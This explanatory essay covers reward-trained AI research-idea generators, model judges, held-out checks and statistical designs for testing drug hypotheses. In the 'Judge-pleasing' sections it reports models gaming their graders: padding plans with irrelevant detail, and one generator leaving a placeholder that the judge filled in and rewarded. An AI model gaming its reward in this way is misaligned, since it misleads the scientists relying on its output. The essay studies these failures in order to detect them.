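*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. For a goal about improving the instructions that language models use to operate software tools, one item required the method to work without human intervention.

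A frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans using a rubric that the model writing them couldn't see. A plan got credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words, because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

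The grader's scores rose throughout training. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in the reward, agreed with the grader's at first but began to diverge after about 120 steps. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the grader's scores. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

The trained model also did better when people judged the plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They expected its plan to lead to better research in 73% of comparisons, but found it clearer to carry out in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%.

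Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73% is a forecast. Such forecasts can be too favourable. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, ratings fell more for model-written ideas than for human-written ones after experts had carried them out.

For medical goals, the evidence is weaker because only models judged the plans. The three judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude had also helped select the training data and the stopping point, so it was not fully independent. On machine-learning plans, the majority vote of model judges agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

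### Training on citations and published ideas

A reward can be based on citations instead of a model's opinion. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They used a version of the judge that was right on 77% of test pairs to train an idea generator. The generator wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

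Three other models, acting as independent judges and deciding by majority vote, preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. However, Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with an earlier version of the training judge, which hadn't yet learned from citations, and that generator won 73% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over an even split therefore didn't depend on the citation data. The generator may have learned to write better ideas, or to match preferences that language models share. Adding more model judges can't show which, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas experimentally.

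Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also use citations as a reward but try to make the evaluation less circular. They compare each generated idea with past ideas for the same research goal and weight each comparison according to how well cited the past idea became, so the evaluation depends on something outside the judge. But citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, and researchers also cite claims they go on to refute.

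*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator on research questions from published machine-learning papers. The reward was 1 if its idea matched the paper's and 0 otherwise. Experts then rated ideas for 30 open questions from PhD students. The trained system scored higher than the original model on novelty and effectiveness, but part of its lead may come from selection, because it wrote ten ideas and submitted the one it rated most novel.

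*COGTRL* (2026) tested trained idea generators on a rubric not used in training, with two Claude models as judges. Its method scored highest overall with both judges. Feasibility again did worse than the other qualities, as the table shows. The COGTRL figures are from Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

| Study and model | Judge | Novelty, before → after | Feasibility, before → after |
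|---|---|---|---|
| Salimi and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B | Experts, 1 to 5 | 2.83 → 3.43 | 3.29 → 3.13 |
| *COGTRL*, Llama 3.2 3B | Claude | 43.4 → 61.2 | 59.8 → 57.2 |
| The same model, trained with GRPO | Claude | 43.4 → 54.0 | 59.8 → 42.1 |
| *COGTRL*, Qwen 2.5 3B | Claude | 45.8 → 53.4 | 49.7 → 45.6 |
| The same model, trained with GRPO | Claude | 45.8 → 51.2 | 49.7 → 43.7 |

Some of the drops are small, but all are consistent with the experts' verdict on the rubric-trained plans. This is likely because an extra step can satisfy another rubric item or make an idea look more ambitious, and the judge doesn't have to carry it out. In a wet laboratory, one unnecessary step can take weeks. In the rubric experiment, the original Qwen model rated the trained model's plans as more efficient as training went on, while Claude rated them as less efficient.

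These studies show that training on an interim score can produce ideas that independent readers prefer. But they all concern computer science or rely on model judges, and none of these gains was measured by carrying out the ideas.

### Judge-pleasing seen in experiments

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompts for their judge and read what the generator wrote during training. The generator produced overlong ideas, vague ones, and ones full of specific but irrelevant detail. In the most striking case, it left the idea out and wrote a placeholder where the answer should have been. The judge, which was given both the question and the published abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and awarded a 1.

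Access to the correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge is reliable. Robin's and Co-Scientist's judges have no such answer to copy, but they could make a similar mistake if a proposal names a drug and they supply the mechanism from memory.

Judges also reward good presentation. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varied the style of research ideas and found that model judges were sensitive to style but weak at detecting differences in substance. Style affected clarity scores most, followed by feasibility scores, so some of the feasibility changes Claude reported above may reflect wording. A tool that separates an idea's content from its style helped, although the rankings remained somewhat unstable. Shahhosseini and colleagues report that even judges trained to copy human scores often overfit to the raters' biases or to patterns of wording.

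Optimising for a judge's approval may produce biomedical hypotheses whose mechanisms read well but have little support. The enzyme study *HypoKG* found a similar pattern, in which models given the least evidence often scored highest. Those models hadn't been trained against the judge, so the study shows a weakness that training could exploit but doesn't show that happening.

### Judge-pleasing that is only inferred

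Restating well-cited results is a safe way to score well with a judge that prioritises existing evidence, as Robin's does. Salimi and colleagues go further and reward the generator for reproducing a published idea, which they acknowledge may favour proposals that resemble well-known work. But nobody has shown that a judge caused a system to drift towards restatement. Most of Co-Scientist's and Robin's laboratory successes had earlier evidence behind them, which could be due to the judge's influence or to a good literature search.

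The system may also produce claims that no assay could refute. The vague ideas in Salimi and colleagues' experiment were machine-learning methods, and the biomedical equivalent would be "Drug 17 may help by calming the immune response". Unless the judge penalises vagueness, it has less to criticise in a claim like this than in one that specifies a dose.

A citation reward could also push proposals towards popular targets. In one published example, Tong and colleagues' judge chose a paper partly because optimisation algorithms seemed a more enduring topic than data synthesis. The judge learned more than topic popularity, since training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched for topic or for author and institution. But even a small preference for popular targets could produce a list of five drugs that all act on the same protein and fail together. Models already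 propose few null hypotheses, and a reward for expected impact is unlikely to encourage more.

The evidence for judges favouring their own model family is weaker still. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared two idea-generating systems using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. Both preferred the same system on average, but in one comparison GPT-5.6 Sol gave that system 77% of the points and Claude gave it 34%. The choice of judge can therefore reverse a result. This doesn't establish family bias, which would require ideas from both families and a trustworthy verdict on which were better. In Bansal and colleagues' machine-learning experiments, models did not favour their own ideas.

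### Does Co-Scientist search for what its judge likes?

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes Co-Scientist as performing "black-box optimisation in natural-language hypothesis space" and using an internal model judge to measure success. He objects that Co-Scientist does not assign explicit probabilities to competing mechanisms, calculate how well each one predicts data, or choose experiments for the information they would give.

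Murphy's own system uses a language model to propose equations, then weights each by how well it fits the measurements. Confident wording doesn't affect an equation's fit, so this score is much harder to inflate. However, the method needs hypotheses that predict numbers. A claim like "This drug slows the new virus" would have to become a quantitative model before the method could score it, and somebody would still need to collect the data. Murphy tested the method on simulations of chemical reactions, diabetes patients and neurons, and did not compare it with Co-Scientist.

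The tournament rating isn't Co-Scientist's direct target. Its agents' task is to write sound hypotheses, literature searches and reviews constrain what they write, and no training step adjusts the model to raise its Elo rating. The system is therefore under less optimisation pressure than a model trained for thousands of steps.

Co-Scientist's evolution and meta-review agents feed the judge's preferences back into new hypotheses, so traits the judge rates highly will become more common, whether or not any agent is trying to raise ratings. Murphy is right about the structure of the search, but that alone doesn't show that the search has gone past the point where quality falls. Robin is less exposed to this problem because its drug tournament only sorts a finished list.

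Independent judges or experiments could compare early and late hypotheses from the same Co-Scientist run. If the late ones' advantage were smaller than the ratings predict, the difference would be an estimate of how much of the rise in ratings came from persuasiveness. The published laboratory tests don't allow this comparison because they cover only hypotheses chosen from the ranked lists.

### Held-out judges

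A held-out judge is one whose scores never influence what the system writes. In the three-part model, the winner among 1,000 hypotheses has a score of 5.6 and a truth of 1.9. A second judge with entirely different tastes would give it about 1.9, revealing that the first score was inflated, but one with the same tastes would give it 3.7, as would the first judge on a second reading. Agreement between judges is therefore reassuring only if their tastes differ, and models trained on much the same text may have similar tastes.

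The held-out judge in Goel and colleagues' experiment revealed the divergence at step 120. But each time developers use such a judge to choose a prompt or a stopping point, they also select for its errors. Human experts who see the results only once, as in that study, are a better final check.

Salimi and colleagues made their judge stricter by having three copies of the same model, two analysts and an evaluator, debate whether an idea matches the published one. On 177 examples labelled by experts, about 85% of a single judge's acceptances were correct, compared with all of the debating judge's. But the debating judge accepted only 30% of the good ideas.

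The perfect score is uncertain because it rests on few accepted ideas. If 90 of the 177 ideas were good, the judge accepted about 27, and a judge with a true error rate of about 10% could make no mistakes in 27. The team had also compared its many prompts and designs on the same 177 examples, which may have inflated the score.

### Planted false hypotheses

A laboratory can test for decoys by adding hypotheses it knows are false and seeing how high they rank. Its own unpublished negative results are ideal, because the judge can't have read about them. The system should write the case for each planted hypothesis as thoroughly as it does for the others, because a dull one written by hand would test only whether the judge can reject dull writing.

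This method can find common weaknesses with few examples but needs many to find rare ones. If decoys make up 1% of what the system writes, 20 planted hypotheses would include no decoys about 82% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 300. Salimi and colleagues' 177 examples served a similar purpose, since they came from several training runs and included the generator's attempts to exploit the judge.

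### Required refutation conditions

Requiring a system to state which result would count against each hypothesis removes claims that no experiment could refute, but it doesn't make the remaining claims more likely to be true. The system can still make a hypothesis hard to refute by predicting an effect so small that almost any result would count as support.

Awarding points for specificity is also risky. "Detailed specific solution" was one of the seven guidelines in Goel and colleagues' experiment, and at first the plans broke it more often than any other. The original Qwen model's grades showed steady improvement, but after about step 140 the stronger judge's grades no longer did. It would be safer for the laboratory to set the assay and the minimum effect, and to reject any hypothesis that doesn't meet them before the tournament starts. Extra detail would earn no points under this rule,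 although it might still raise the judge's score.

### Early stopping

Stopping training early limits how far the system can exploit the judge. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner and did not measurably improve the best trade-off. Goel and colleagues got better results without the penalty. Under Claude's grading, a smaller model satisfied 29.7% of rubric items without it and 23.3% with it, so the penalty can also prevent real improvement.

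It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see when quality peaked because they had a gold score for every answer, and Goel and colleagues relied on a stronger judge. If that judge has the same biases as the grader, its scores will keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, and the team will stop too late. The laboratory with 30 drugs could find the peak only by testing hypotheses from several stages of the search, including some that the judge ranked low.

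## Choosing which hypotheses to test so that the score is tested too

A laboratory that can test five of 30 drugs will usually test the five with the highest scores. It then learns about those drugs but very little about the score, which it will want to use again for the next disease. It can learn about both by including some lower-scoring drugs, although it should expect slightly fewer hits.

### What a better score is worth

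Suppose that scores and experimental results both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations from its mean. If a laboratory tests the share $p$ of candidates with the highest scores, their average result is

$$r\,i,\qquad i=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

Here $r$ is the score's predictive validity, $z$ is the lowest score that qualifies for testing, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. The selection intensity $i$ is the average score of the tested group. In the last column of the table, a drug counts as working if its result is in the top tenth of all candidates.

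| Candidates for five tests | Selection intensity | Predictive validity | Average result | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (testing the top sixth) | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 19% |
| 500 (testing the top hundredth) | 2.67 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 30 (testing the top sixth) | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 29% |

The formula assumes a large pool, and with exactly 30 candidates the first average is 0.43. Raising the validity from 0.30 to 0.53 helps about as much as adding 470 candidates.

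*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applied the same kind of model to drug discovery. It varied how many candidates a company screens and how strongly the screen's results correlate with success in patients. When successful drugs are rare, adding 0.1 to that correlation often raised the hit rate more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, screening far more candidates barely helped.

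They offer this as an explanation for why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and test molecules far faster. They hypothesize that the best disease models led to successful treatments and then fell out of use, which left researchers with models that predict less well. They haven't shown that this happened, and they concede that most estimates of predictive validity are educated guesses.

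An AI research assistant also increases the number of candidates, which helps a laboratory that has only 30. Going from 30 to 300 raises the average result from 0.45 to 0.75, while raising the validity to 0.4 instead raises it only to 0.60. But going from 300 to 3,000 adds 0.22, slightly less than the 0.25 gained by adding 0.1 to the validity. Adding candidates is also riskier than raising the validity, because a judge with heavy-tailed errors can pick worse drugs from a longer list.

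Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily help. Scannell and Bosley found that a second filter can lower the hit rate if it agrees closely with the first but predicts the final outcome poorly. Two language models that rate hypotheses similarly could easily be such a pair.

### Filling the five places

The laboratory could divide its batch as follows:

| Places | How the laboratory chooses | What the results show |
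|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two highest scores | Whether the score's favourites work |
| 1 | Experts who haven't seen the scores | Whether experts find drugs that the score misses |
| 2 | A random draw from the other 27 | How often the drugs that the score passed over work |
| Extra wells | Compounds with known effects | Whether the assay works |

The experts choose first, from an alphabetical list. If they pick one of the two top-ranked drugs, the laboratory records the agreement and takes their next choice. In the leukaemia experiment, by contrast, oncologists chose from drugs that Co-Scientist had already ranked.

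A computer should make the random draw, because a scientist who picks "at random" tends to avoid drugs that look hopeless. The laboratory can remove drugs it could never test, such as ones nobody can supply, but only before the draw. Every remaining drug must have some chance of being tested. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a condition for methods that allow unequal chances of testing.

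The extra wells hold at least one compound that stops the virus in these cells and one that does nothing. For a new virus, the active compound may have to be one that stops a close relative. If the active compound fails, a batch without hits is probably better evidence of a faulty assay than of ineffective drugs. Researchers who study health records use a similar check. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* proposes judging changes to a study's design by how well they perform on control hypotheses, which have known answers.

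Scannell and Bosley recommend a standard collection of drugs and chemical probes for each area of medicine, so that researchers can compare disease models on the same compounds. These compounds test the assay, but results on them shouldn't count as evidence that the score is valid, because a language model may have read about their effects.

### Recording predictions and hiding labels

Before the assay starts, the laboratory saves the whole ranking, the model version and prompt that produced it, and the result that will count as a hit. It also records each drug's predicted probability of being a hit. Tournament ratings don't provide these probabilities, so the laboratory has to ask the judge for them or estimate them from how drugs with similar ranks did in earlier batches. The sum of the 30 probabilities is the expected number of hits, which the laboratory can immediately check for plausibility.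 If every drug is given a 40% chance, the expected number is 12.

Someone outside the experiment then replaces the drug names with codes and assigns the samples to random positions on the plate. The people who run the assay and analyse the data don't see the names until they have settled the results. Hiding the names matters most when the analysis needs judgement, as it did with Robin's ripasudil data, because an analyst who knows the ranking could favour the interpretation that supports it.

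According to *Scientific productivity*, a study of research incentives, nonclinical studies rarely use blinding or randomisation, and negative results make up only 10% of published papers. All the clinical trials it examined were randomised, 92% were blinded, and about half had negative results. Clinical and nonclinical studies differ in many other ways, so blinding may explain only part of the difference in negative results.

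### How many tests it takes to check the score

Five results can't measure a correlation. If the laboratory observes a correlation of 0.3 in five drugs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.79 to 0.93. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of tests that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+3$$

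For a correlation of 0.3, that is 85 tests, or 17 batches of five, provided the drugs cover the full range of scores. If the laboratory tests only high-scoring drugs, range restriction weakens the correlation to

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of the tested drugs' scores divided by that of all the scores. In the top sixth of a bell curve, $u$ is 0.45.

| Drugs tested and result recorded | Correlation in the tested drugs | Tests needed |
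|---|---|---|
| Full range, measured amount of virus | 0.30 | 85 |
| Top sixth only, measured amount of virus | 0.14 | about 400 |
| Half from the top sixth and half from the bottom sixth, measured amount of virus | 0.44 | about 40 |
| Full range, pass or fail with a 10% base rate | 0.18 | about 250 |

Testing the two extremes needs the fewest experiments, but it relies heavily on the bell-curve assumption and can't show whether the score works in the middle of the list. The 0.44 also has to be converted back before it is quoted as the score's validity. Recording how much virus remains in each sample is worthwhile because reducing that measurement to pass or fail roughly triples the number of tests (last row).

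Drug designers have run much larger checks on docking scores, which are a program's estimates of how well molecules fit a target protein. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, investigators typically look only at the top 0.01% or 0.001% of molecules, or even fewer. If a score's validity were 0.3 across all molecules, its correlation with test results within the top 0.01% would be only about 0.07, and detecting that would take about 1,500 tests.

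*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports testing 1,521 molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. Hit rates improved steadily with the docking score. But when the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521, the hit rate stabilized only once a sample included several hundred molecules. Hit rates also rose with the score in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, which acknowledges that one of its two screens, with 34 molecules tested, was too small.

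A laboratory that tests five drugs at a time has to combine many batches or share results with other laboratories to test the score. It should use the same judge and assay for every batch and compare ranks within each disease, because ratings from separate tournaments have no common zero point.

### Estimating how many of the 30 drugs work

The random draws also let the laboratory estimate the base rate among the 30 drugs. The method is prediction-powered inference, which combines predictions for every candidate with results for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it without making any assumptions about the accuracy of the predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a version for candidates with unequal chances of being tested:

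$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-f_i)\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted probability that drug $i$ works, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being tested. If the laboratory tests the drug, $\xi_i$ is 1 and $Y_i$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a failure. If it doesn't, $\xi_i$ is 0 and only the prediction counts.

Dividing by $\pi_i$ lets each randomly chosen drug represent others that the laboratory could have drawn. If a drug has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, its prediction error is multiplied by ten but enters the sum only one time in ten. Over many possible draws, each drug contributes $f_i+(Y_i-f_i)=Y_i$ on average, so bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

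In the batch of five, the two top-ranked drugs and the experts' choice are certain to be tested, so each has a weight of 1. The other 27 drugs each have a 2 in 27 chance of being tested, so each has a weight of 13.5. Suppose the judge gives the top two drugs a 60% chance each of working, the experts' choice 20%, and the other 27 an average of 20%. These probabilities add up to a prediction of 6.8 working drugs.

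Now suppose one top-ranked drug works, the other fails, and the experts' choice works. Both random drugs fail, after predictions of 10% and 30%. The estimated number of working drugs is

$$6.8+(1-0.6)+(0-0.6)+(1-0.2)+13.5(0-0.1)+13.5(0-0.3)=2.0$$

That is a base rate of about 7%. If one of the two random drugs had worked, the estimate would have been 15.5 drugs, or 52%. A single batch can't determine the base rate, but the errors tend to cancel when the laboratory averages the estimates from many batches.

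Predictions save few tests unless they are accurate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with a large pool of predictions, the number of tests needed falls by a fraction of about $r^2$, where $r$ is the predictions' validity. A validity of 0.3 saves about 9% of the tests, and a validity of 0.7 saves about half.

In a very small sample, using the predictions can make the estimate worse. The tuned version of the method multiplies every prediction by a weight estimated from the same few results. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, for normally distributed data, this version beats ignoring the predictions only if their correlation with the results exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of tests. With five tests the threshold is 0.58, and a score with a validity of 0.3 needs at least 14 tests. The laboratory can instead fix a small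 weight in advance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight.

The laboratory also can't use the same results both to retrain the score and to check the retrained version. Song and colleagues showed with housing data that such reuse makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Once the laboratory has more results, it could stop giving the remaining drugs equal chances of being tested. Zrnic and Candès recommend testing a candidate more often when the model is likely to be wrong about it. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) specifies that the chance of a test should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For a pass-or-fail result with a well-calibrated probability $f$, this square root is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so a drug with a 50% chance of working should be tested about 1.7 times as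 often as one with a 10% chance.

Zrnic and Candès report that, in experiments on opinion polls, census records and proteins, their approach can need over 80% fewer measurements than a conventional estimate. This saving depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to when it is likely to be wrong. Confidence was not a good guide for the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested on scientific experiments, so a laboratory with a new score is safer giving every hypothesis an equal chance of being tested.

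### Hits now or information for later

Bayesian experimental design offers a way to decide how many places to give to each kind of drug. Murphy's system for discovering equations uses it: given several possible explanations, it looks for the experiment whose result should do most to tell them apart. The measure is the expected information gain. For an experiment that either succeeds or fails, it is

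$$H(\bar q)-\overline{H(q)},\qquad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the chance of success under one explanation and the bars are averages over the explanations. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives the amount of uncertainty about the explanations that one result should remove.

The laboratory can apply this to the score. Consider three possibilities:

- The score is good, and 40% of the top five drugs work but only 4% of the other 25.
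- The score is useless, and 10% of drugs work wherever they rank.
- The score is useless but the assay is easy to pass, and 40% of drugs work wherever they rank.

| Possibilities to tell apart, all equally likely | Gain from testing a top-five drug | Gain from testing a lower-ranked drug |
|---|---|---|
| Good score, or useless score with 10% working | 0.091 bits | 0.010 bits |
| Good score, or useless score with 40% working | 0 bits | 0.154 bits |
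| All three | 0.078 bits | 0.119 bits |

Testing a top-ranked drug can't show whether the score is good or the assay is easy, because the drug has a 40% chance of working in both cases. For the same reason, the published hit rates of Co-Scientist and Robin don't show how good their rankings are. But if the laboratory already knows that few drugs pass the assay, testing top-ranked drugs is the better way to check the score. If all three possibilities are still open, testing the lower-ranked drug is more informative, but that drug has an 18% chance of working, compared with 30% for the top-ranked one.

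Information gain does not include the value of finding a treatment. Bandit methods include it by choosing the tests expected to lead to the most hits in the long run. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

Suppose the score's top picks have worked 20% of the time over many tests, and nobody has tested the experts' picks. The laboratory thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the experts' picks work 40% of the time and a two-in-three chance that they work 5% of the time, which gives an expected success rate of 17%. If the laboratory has only one test left, it should test the score's top pick.

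If the laboratory has 20 more tests to come after this one, it should test an expert's pick now. This lowers the expected number of hits from the current test by about 0.03. The pick has a 17% chance of working, and a success would raise the expected hit rate of the experts' picks to 33%. The laboratory would then switch to the experts' picks and gain 0.13 expected hits on each later test. The expected gain is 0.17 × 0.13 × 20, or about 0.43 hits, which is 13 times the expected loss.

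Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Here it would give the experts' picks a third of the places at first, 80% after one success and 24% after one failure. A slow laboratory has to fill all five places before any of their results arrive, so the method adapts only from batch to batch.

Adapting each drug's chance of being tested to earlier data also complicates the statistics, because it can create dependencies between the results (*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). The laboratory should record the chances it used in every batch and keep at least one place for a drug drawn at random, so that a run of bad luck can't permanently exclude the lower-ranked drugs.

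### Do low-ranked tests waste scarce assays?

A scientist with five tests and sick patients may reasonably object to using two of them on drugs that ranked low. The number of hits lost depends on how good the score is. With a validity of 0.3, the hit rate is 19% for the top five drugs and about 8% for the other 25, so moving two tests to the random draw loses about 0.2 hits per batch. If the score is useless, the move loses no hits on average.

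The objection is stronger when the score is good. If 40% of the top-ranked drugs work and 4% of the others do, filling two places at random loses about 0.7 hits per batch. But a difference that large would usually show up after about 17 tests of each kind, and the laboratory could then cut the random draws to one per batch. If the rates were 19% and 8%, the random draws would lose few hits, but telling the rates apart by counting hits would take about 150 tests of each kind, more than most laboratories could run.

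Low-ranked drugs can also work, as the heartburn tablet in hypothesis B does. A laboratory that tests only top-ranked drugs would never discover that its score ranks drugs like this one too low.

The objection is right when there will be no later batch. The laboratory then has no use for information about the score, although other laboratories may still benefit from it. Its best choice is the five drugs most likely to work. Expensive experiments are also a legitimate concern. A laboratory that tests its best drugs in animals could test the randomly drawn ones only in cell lines, where testing costs least, but it would then learn how well the score predicts results in cell lines, not in animals.

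## Using late laboratory results as a reward

A laboratory that tests five compounds every six weeks gets about 43 results a year. If 10% of the compounds work, about four will be hits. This is far too little data to train a hypothesis generator. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) used 640,730 problems to train ether0, a model that designs and modifies molecules. The laboratory would need almost 15,000 years to produce that many results. *OwkinZero* (2025) describes drug discovery models trained on a collection of over 300,000 questions with checkable answers.

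Many of its batches would also teach a generator nothing. ether0's developers used GRPO, which rewards several answers to the same question and compares them. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of five drugs works, the working drug gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5 each. If all five fail, their rewards are equal and the model has no difference to learn from. With a 10% base rate, this happens in 59% of batches.

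Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model kept learning from a single training example. That doesn't help a wet laboratory, because in the earlier work a program could check each new attempt with very little computation, while a laboratory has to run another assay each time.

### What to do with 43 results

The laboratory has cheaper ways to use its results. The amounts of data in the table are rough.

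| Use of the results | Data needed | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Put them in the system's prompt | One batch | From the start, for the same disease |
| Recalibrate the score | Dozens of results | When predicted and actual hit rates clearly differ |
| Retrain the reward model | Thousands of comparisons | When laboratories pool results from the same assay |
| Train the generator | Tens of thousands of graded answers | When a fast test measures the real goal |

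Robin used the first method when it proposed ripasudil. The method can work after a single batch, as long as someone has checked the analysis, because the language model can already name other drugs that block the same enzyme.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities attached to a score. Suppose the judge's predictions averaged 30% for the year's 43 drugs, but only five drugs (12%) worked. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 4% to 25%, so the predictions were too high. The simplest correction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of every prediction. Subtracting 1.2 would turn a prediction of 60% into 31% and one of 20% into 7%.

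This helps the laboratory decide whether a batch is worth its cost, but it doesn't change the ranking. To do that, the laboratory could fit new weights for the judge's criteria. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten hits per weight, so collecting enough hits for the five criteria of Robin's judge would take more than 11 years at four hits a year.

Retraining a reward model takes even longer if it requires about 2,000 comparisons, the threshold Gao and colleagues found for chat models. A batch of five with one hit gives four informative comparisons. Even if every batch had a hit, the laboratory would collect only about 35 comparisons a year, so reaching 2,000 would take 58 years. A judge that already knows some biology might need fewer comparisons, but probably still too many for one laboratory.

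A small number of results is much more informative when each hypothesis predicts numbers. In each of three illustrative problems, Murphy's equation-finding system had 15 experiments to explain a simulated chemical reaction. Its equations predicted new experiments with errors of 0.002, 0.033 and 0.115, so two of the three were within the passing limit of 0.05. Each experiment returned a number, the reaction rate, whereas a drug screen often returns a pass or a fail.

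### Correcting for errors in the assay

Suppose again that the base rate is 10% and that the assay detects 80% of working drugs and passes 5% of useless ones. A drug with one positive result then has about a 64% chance of working. The same kind of calculation gives the chance that a drug works after any combination of results, if the errors in repeated tests are independent.

| Results for one drug | Chance that it works |
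|---|---|
| Two positives | 97% |
| One positive | 64% |
| One positive and one negative | 27% |
| No valid result | 10% |
| One negative | 2.3% |
| Two negatives | 0.5% |

The laboratory can use these probabilities as the reward, so that a drug with one positive result gets a reward of 0.64 instead of 1. If every drug has had exactly one test, this correction doesn't change the advantages that GRPO computes. Rewards of 0.64 and 0.023 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The correction matters once some drugs have more evidence than others. A drug with two positive results then gets 0.97, and a drug with one positive and one negative gets 0.27.

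A second positive is weaker evidence if the two tests' errors are not independent. Some compounds glow or kill the cells, and these may give a false positive in the same assay every time. If every false positive repeats, a second positive leaves the probability at about 59%. A second assay that measures the virus in a different way protects better against false positives than repeating the first.

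The base rate in this calculation should come from earlier tests of drugs chosen in the same way, not from the judge's own prediction for each drug. If the judge gives a drug a 40% chance, a single positive result raises that chance to 91%, so part of the reward would reflect the judge's opinion rather than the test result.

### Negative and inconclusive results

A negative result lowers the probability that a drug works from 10% to 2.3%, but only if the assay detects most working drugs. If it detected only half of them, a negative result would lower the probability to 5.5%. The record should also state the cell line and the dose, because a system that reads only "failed" may drop a whole class of drugs.

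An experiment is inconclusive if the known active compound failed too, or if the drug didn't dissolve. Such an experiment gives no information about the hypothesis, so the probability stays at 10%. Counting it as a failure would teach the system to avoid drugs that are hard to test. But if the 10% were used as the reward, a hypothesis that is probably false would get a higher reward from an inconclusive test than from a sound one. The laboratory should leave inconclusive tests out of the training data and repeat them if it can.

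The laboratory has to define "inconclusive" before it sees the results. Otherwise, somebody who likes a hypothesis can always find a fault in the experiment that went against it. Some missing measurements are also informative. If a drug kills the cells in an antiviral test, nobody can measure its effect on the virus, but the laboratory has learned that the drug is toxic at that dose.

### Idea, protocol or execution

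An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, because the protocol doesn't suit it, or because somebody made a mistake at the bench. Suppose the chance that each part is sound is 30% for the idea, 70% for the protocol and 90% for the execution. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that a hit requires all three. A hit then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 19%. After a failure, the chance that the idea was right is

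$$\frac{0.30-0.189}{1-0.189}\approx0.14$$

| Part | Before the test | After a failure | After a failure in which the active control worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 30% | 14% | 11% |
| Protocol | 70% | 63% | 62% |
| Execution | 90% | 88% | 100% |

The idea is the most likely cause of the failure because it was the least certain part. The control rules out faulty execution but provides little evidence about whether the dose suited this drug. Measuring how much of the drug entered the cells would test the dose. A system that trains separate components to write ideas and protocols could reward each with the probability that its part was sound, instead of giving both a zero.

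Another option is to reward the protocol without running it. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* takes this approach, using over 12,000 structured protocols from 27 areas of biology. Such a reward can catch a missing or misplaced step, but a complete and well-ordered protocol may still use the wrong dose.
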